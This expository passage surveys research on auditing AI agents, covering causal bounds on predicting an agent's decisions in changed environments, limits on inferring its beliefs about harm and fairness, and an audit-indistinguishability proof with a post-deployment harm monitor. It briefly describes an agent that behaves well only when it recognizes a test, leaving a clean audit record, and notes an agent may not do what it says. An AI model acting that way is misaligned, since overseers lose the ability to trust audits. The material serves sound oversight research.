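The theorem is about all the answers at a level, so an auditor can still answer a particular question with the right assumptions. For example, adjusting for damaged goods gave the true effect of the note. To predict behaviour in a new environment, the auditor needs assumptions that link the agent's old choices to its new ones.

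### An agent with its own causal model

Bellot and colleagues work out how far one such set of assumptions goes. They treat the agent as if it had its own causal model of its surroundings, M̂, and chose the policy π (a rule that turns what it observes into decisions) with the highest expected utility in that model:

π maximizes E[Y | do(π)], calculated in M̂

Y is a utility between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see, such as a training signal. The model only has to reproduce the agent's choices, so the argument doesn't depend on what the network computes internally or on whether that computation has a unique explanation.

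The observer knows P_d(V), the distribution of all recorded variables V after each decision d. A further assumption, called grounding, connects this to the agent's model:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

The observer assumes that the agent's beliefs about what follows each of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. Bellot and colleagues consider this reasonable for an agent that learned by trial and error there. The observer also needs the positivity assumption again, which requires the agent to have tried every decision at least occasionally.

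A grounded agent is predictable as long as its environment doesn't change, because the observer can calculate which decision is best. For a changed environment, Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability. An agent is weakly predictable if at least one decision is inferior in every model that fits the data and the assumptions, so the observer can be sure the agent won't take it. It is strongly predictable if a single decision is best in all of those models.

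### Five types of patient and two models

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, but nobody can see a patient's type. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments lead to recovery in two internal models the AI might have.

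| Type | Usual pressure | At the usual pressure, both models | Pressure held at 1, first model | Pressure held at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Only treatment 1 | Neither | Only treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Only treatment 0 | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 0 |
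| Recovery rate with treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Recovery rate with treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At the usual pressures, the two models produce identical data, and in both the AI prefers treatment 1. When the drug holds the pressure at 1, an AI with the first model still prefers treatment 1 (0.8 against 0.2), but an AI with the second prefers treatment 0 (0.8 against 0.4). The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose pressure is 1 anyway, but disagree about the other three types. Those three never have a pressure of 1 in the data, so observing more patients would not show which model is correct.

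### When an observer can rule out a decision

Theorem 1 in the paper gives an exact test for such cases. Suppose the environment changes by an intervention that sets Z = z, and the agent faces situation c. For each decision, the observer needs three quantities from the data: a, the share of cases in which both c and z occurred; u, the average utility in those cases; and m, the share of cases in which Z had some other value. The observer can rule out decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

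u_d a_d / (a_d + m_d) > (u_d* a_d* + m_d*) / (a_d* + m_d*)

The left side is the lowest expected utility of d in any grounded model, and the right side is the highest expected utility of d*. A pair of decisions therefore passes the test if d at its worst is still better than d* at its best. If no pair passes, some grounded models rank the decisions differently from others, and the observer can't rule out any of them.

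The calculation is easier if the AI chooses one treatment for everybody, because both denominators are then 1. In the data, 40% of patients have a pressure of 1. Patients who have that pressure and recover make up 20% of the total with treatment 0 and 40% with treatment 1. The other 60% of patients could all fail to recover at a pressure of 1, or all recover. The recovery rate with the pressure held at 1 can therefore be anywhere in these ranges:

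- treatment 0: from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8
- treatment 1: from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

Treatment 1 could do up to 0.4 worse than treatment 0, and treatment 0 could do up to 0.8 worse than treatment 1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

When the decision doesn't affect Z, as here, the test reduces to a simple rule. The advantage of one decision, counting only successes that occurred while Z already had its new value, must be larger than the share of cases in which Z had some other value. Here the advantage is 0.2 and the share is 0.6, so the test fails. If 90% of patients had a pressure of 1, an advantage of just over 0.1 would be enough. An observer can therefore predict behaviour much better under conditions that were common in the data than under rare ones, but auditors often want predictions about rare and dangerous conditions.

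Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer doesn't know what, no amount of data on the AI's past behaviour rules out any decision. Knowing part of the change helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have a pressure of 1, and the observer knows only that percentage. The observer can then conclude that, for patients with a pressure of 1, treatment 1 is at most about 0.55 worse than treatment 0. Without that knowledge, it could be worse by as much as 1.

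### Assumptions that narrow or widen the range

Knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the AI believes that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause. Outcomes among patients whose pressure is naturally 1 then show what would happen to everybody at that pressure. In the data, all of these patients recover with treatment 1 and half recover with treatment 0, so the AI will choose treatment 1. Both models in the example violate this assumption, because a patient's type affects both pressure and recovery. Bellot and colleagues show that the range also narrows under the weaker assumption that there is no hidden common cause once a further recorded variable is known. The AI itself has to accept whichever assumption is used, because the prediction depends on what the AI believes.

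Data from more environments can also help. If the agent is grounded in several environments where someone has already fixed some of the variables, the observer can use the best bound that any of them gives.

Weaker assumptions about the agent have the opposite effect. The table shows how much worse each treatment could be than the other in the AI's model, with the pressure held at 1.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 compared with 0 | Treatment 0 compared with 1 |
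|---|---|---|
| Grounded AI that values recovery | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs about probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Its own measure of success agrees with at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its own measure of success could be anything | −1 | −1 |

An agent that doesn't reliably choose the better of two similar options is also harder to predict. The observer can then rule out a decision only if an alternative is better than it by some minimum amount.

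These ranges cover every model that fits, however contrived. Training may make some models much more likely than others, so a real agent could be more predictable than the ranges suggest. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that assigning no probabilities to the models may be a limitation. Their other assumptions are generous. They assume unlimited data and no feedback loops, but a tool-using agent acts on the results of its own earlier actions. A language-model agent also may not maximize any fixed utility. The analysis doesn't use anything the agent says about its plans, partly because the agent may not do what it says.

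### What the agent believes about harm and fairness

An auditor may also want to know whether the agent expected its decision to harm somebody. In the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, a decision d harms a patient who would have done better under a baseline decision d₀. The expected harm is the probability, in the AI's own model, that the patient would recover under d₀ but not under d. This is a counterfactual quantity, like the probability of necessity, and the recovery rates limit it to a range:

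max(0, E[Y | d₀] − E[Y | d]) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(E[Y | d₀], 1 − E[Y | d])

(The inequality printed in the paper instead applies to the probability that the patient would recover under both decisions, and it would give a harm of 100% if both treatments cured everybody.) The medical AI's recovery rates are 0.4 with treatment 0 and 0.6 with treatment 1. These rates alone are consistent with the AI believing that giving treatment 1 instead of treatment 0 harms nobody, or that it harms 40% of patients. In both of the example's models, the figure is 20% at the usual pressures, because only type 3 does worse with treatment 1.

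Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Suppose that members of one group have a good outcome 70% of the time after a decision. The decision is counterfactually fair, in the AI's view, if the same people would have done equally well as members of the other group. Nobody ever observes them as members of the other group, so the AI could believe that their success rate would then have been anything from 0 to 100%, which is between 70 percentage points lower and 30 points higher than the actual rate. Whatever the actual rate, this range of possible differences spans 100 percentage points and includes zero. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that the AI considers its decision unfair, or that it considers it even approximately fair.

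An auditor can still test for discrimination by changing only the name on a résumé and checking whether the agent's decision changes. The theorem instead concerns the agent's beliefs about how people would have fared in another group. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour does constrain the agent's beliefs about a different measure, which compares expected outcomes when the group and all other recorded characteristics are set from outside.

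### Recovering part of an agent's causal model

Observers can learn much more if they see the agent succeed in many different environments. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that adapts to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure (summarized in Ceriscioli, 2026, *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*).

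An extension of the medical example illustrates how an observer could use this. Suppose the observer tells the AI that the second drug will hold the pressure at 1 for a randomly chosen share q of patients, and the AI has to choose one treatment for everybody. In the first model, treatment 1 is better for every value of q. In the second, treatment 1 is 0.2 better at the usual pressures and 0.4 worse when the drug holds the pressure at 1, so its overall advantage is

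0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × q

This reaches zero at q = 1/3. If the AI switches to treatment 0 when q passes that value, the observer can infer the difference of 0.4 between the two recovery rates without looking inside the AI, and can then predict other choices. For example, if treatment 0 had a side effect that lowered utility by 0.3, the AI would still choose it for patients whose pressure is always 1. However, the observer cannot infer the recovery rates themselves, 0.8 and 0.4, from the switching point.

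This is consistent with the limits Bellot and colleagues derive, because the observer has watched the AI choose in both the original environment and changed ones. The AI also has to believe what the observer tells it and respond competently.

Richens and Everitt's theorem applied only to tasks in which the decision affects the agent's utility directly. It excludes Ceriscioli's example of a sprinkler controller rewarded for keeping a lawn moist without wasting water, because the controller's decision affects its reward through the lawn's moisture. The refund agent's decisions also affect its utility through intermediate events, such as a customer's reply. Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan have since extended the result to such tasks and also examined tasks with a sequence of decisions. How much an observer can recover still depends on the type of task, the agent's competence and what the observer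 already knows about the causal structure.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, assume that an agent succeeds at many goals rather than that it adapts to changed environments. They prove that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. Better performance, or success at more complex goals, requires a more accurate model. A highly capable agent may therefore be easier to understand in this respect than a mediocre one. But this model covers only what the agent expects to happen, and an auditor also needs to know which outcomes the agent favours.

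### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers usually represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and look for a function that the observed actions would maximize. Many functions always fit the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward changes none of the agent's choices, and if all outcomes have the same reward, every behaviour is optimal.

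The greater difficulty for prediction is that two different goals can lead to the same actions in every situation observed. Suppose the first shop's fraud check puts a warning on every false claim and on no honest one. An agent that aims to avoid paying false claims will act the same as one that aims to avoid paying claims with a warning. In the second shop, which has no fraud check, the first agent will look for other signs of fraud and the second will pay everybody. An observer could have told them apart in the first shop if the check had been imperfect, provided the agent could recognize a false claim that had no warning.

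Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also produce the same behaviour. An agent that wants to avoid false claims, but believes that every claim without a warning is honest, will also pay everybody in the second shop. To distinguish this agent from the one that only cares about warnings, the auditor could tell both that the second shop has no fraud check. The first should become more careful, while the second has no reason to change. Each such experiment rules out only the combinations of goals and beliefs that would have led to a different choice. Bellot and colleagues' results allow for uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, but mostly assume that the observer can see the utility the agent maximizes. No prediction is possible without any link between the observed utility and the agent's own goal, as the last row of their comparison above shows.

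### Two deployments with the same audit record

An auditor who understands an agent perfectly can still lack information about where it will work. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) studies audits that use stored tests to decide whether to deploy an update to an agent. In one example, a hospital considers a rule that gives on-call clinicians temporary permission to export records. The stored tests show no violations. In one version of the hospital, every permission expires before the next shift. In the other, a separate program renews some permissions, and a later change sends more records of a rare patient group through them. The audit record is the same for both versions because it contains neither configuration.

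Suppose that deploying the update is right in the safe version, or "world", and holding it back is right in the harmful one. The auditor follows some rule for turning the record into a decision, perhaps with an element of chance. Behera and Payal prove a lower limit on its errors:

1. The record has the same distribution in both worlds, and so do any random numbers the rule uses. The rule's decisions therefore also have the same distribution in both.
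2. Let p be the probability that the rule says "deploy", q the probability that it says "hold", and r the probability that it abstains. Then p + q = 1 − r.
3. In the harmful world, "deploy" is wrong, so the rule errs with probability p. In the safe world, "hold" is wrong, so it errs with probability q.
4. The larger of p and q is at least their average, which is (1 − r) / 2.

A rule that abstains 20% of the time therefore errs at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds. Tossing a coin the other 80% of the time would do no worse. As Behera and Payal say, the argument applies standard statistical ideas and isn't a new principle.

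This limit depends on what the record contains. The hospital could tell the two worlds apart by adding the renewal program's configuration to the record, but not by adding more tests of the same kind. Similarly, if an agent behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and the record contains only tests it recognizes, it can leave the same record as an agent that always behaves well.

Behera and Payal turned the argument into a benchmark of 272 simulated pairs of worlds, covering access permissions, scheduling and the sharing of a server. Each pair runs for 50 rounds of updates. All 13,600 records match byte for byte between paired worlds, and nine simple decision rules made the same decisions in both. The theorem guarantees identical decisions for any rule, so this result confirms that the benchmark works as intended but does not show how well real auditing methods perform. The pairs are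 less varied than their number suggests, because all 100 pairs about access permissions present the same pattern of evidence to the rules.

Behera and Payal built the pairs to be indistinguishable, so the benchmark can't show how often such pairs arise in real audits. They don't estimate this frequency, and they describe the hospital case as plausible rather than as evidence from practice.

### Evidence from after deployment

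Fresh data can separate the two worlds. Behera and Payal's monitor records whether harm occurs in each case after the update and keeps a separate count for each group of people affected. For group g after n outcomes, it calculates a margin of error around the observed harm rate:

margin = √( ln(2 / α_g,n) / 2n ), where α_g,n = α / (G n(n + 1))

G is the number of groups and α is the total error probability, which Behera and Payal set at 5%. Dividing α this way lets the auditor check the results after every outcome while keeping the total error probability within 5%. The monitor approves the update if the harm rate plus the margin is at most 15% in every group. It holds the update back if the rate minus the margin is above 15% in any group, and otherwise reports the result as undecided.

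With 20,000 observations per world, the monitor decided correctly in all 272 safe worlds and all 272 harmful ones. A world counted as correct if the monitor was right on at least 16 of 20 simulated data streams. It detected harm sooner than it confirmed safety; after 1,000 observations, it had correctly held back 63% of the harmful updates but approved none of the safe ones.

A second test varied the difficulty across 18 settings. The harm rate was 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points from the 15% threshold, the rare group made up 2%, 10% or 50% of cases, and the monitor received either all of the outcomes or half of them. To meet the criterion in a setting, the monitor had to decide correctly at least 80% of the time in both worlds and approve a harmful update at most 5% of the time, with an allowance for sampling error. It met the criterion in only four settings by 20,000 observations. Another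 method that also allows repeated checks met it in nine, so part of the delay comes from the monitor's conservative formula.

Small groups are a problem for any method. With two groups, the monitor's margin is still 9.5 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes in a group, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 4,200 outcomes. If the group makes up 2% of cases, collecting that many requires about 210,000 observations in total.

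The monitor also relies on harm that has already occurred. In a group with a harm rate above 15%, 1,000 outcomes would include more than 150 cases of harm on average. A limited trial could reduce that number, but only if its participants resemble the people the agent will later affect. The guarantee assumes that harm rates stay constant, that outcomes are independent, and that missing outcomes are no more or less harmful than recorded ones. Somebody also has to list the groups in advance, and the monitor can approve an update that harms a group missing from the list.
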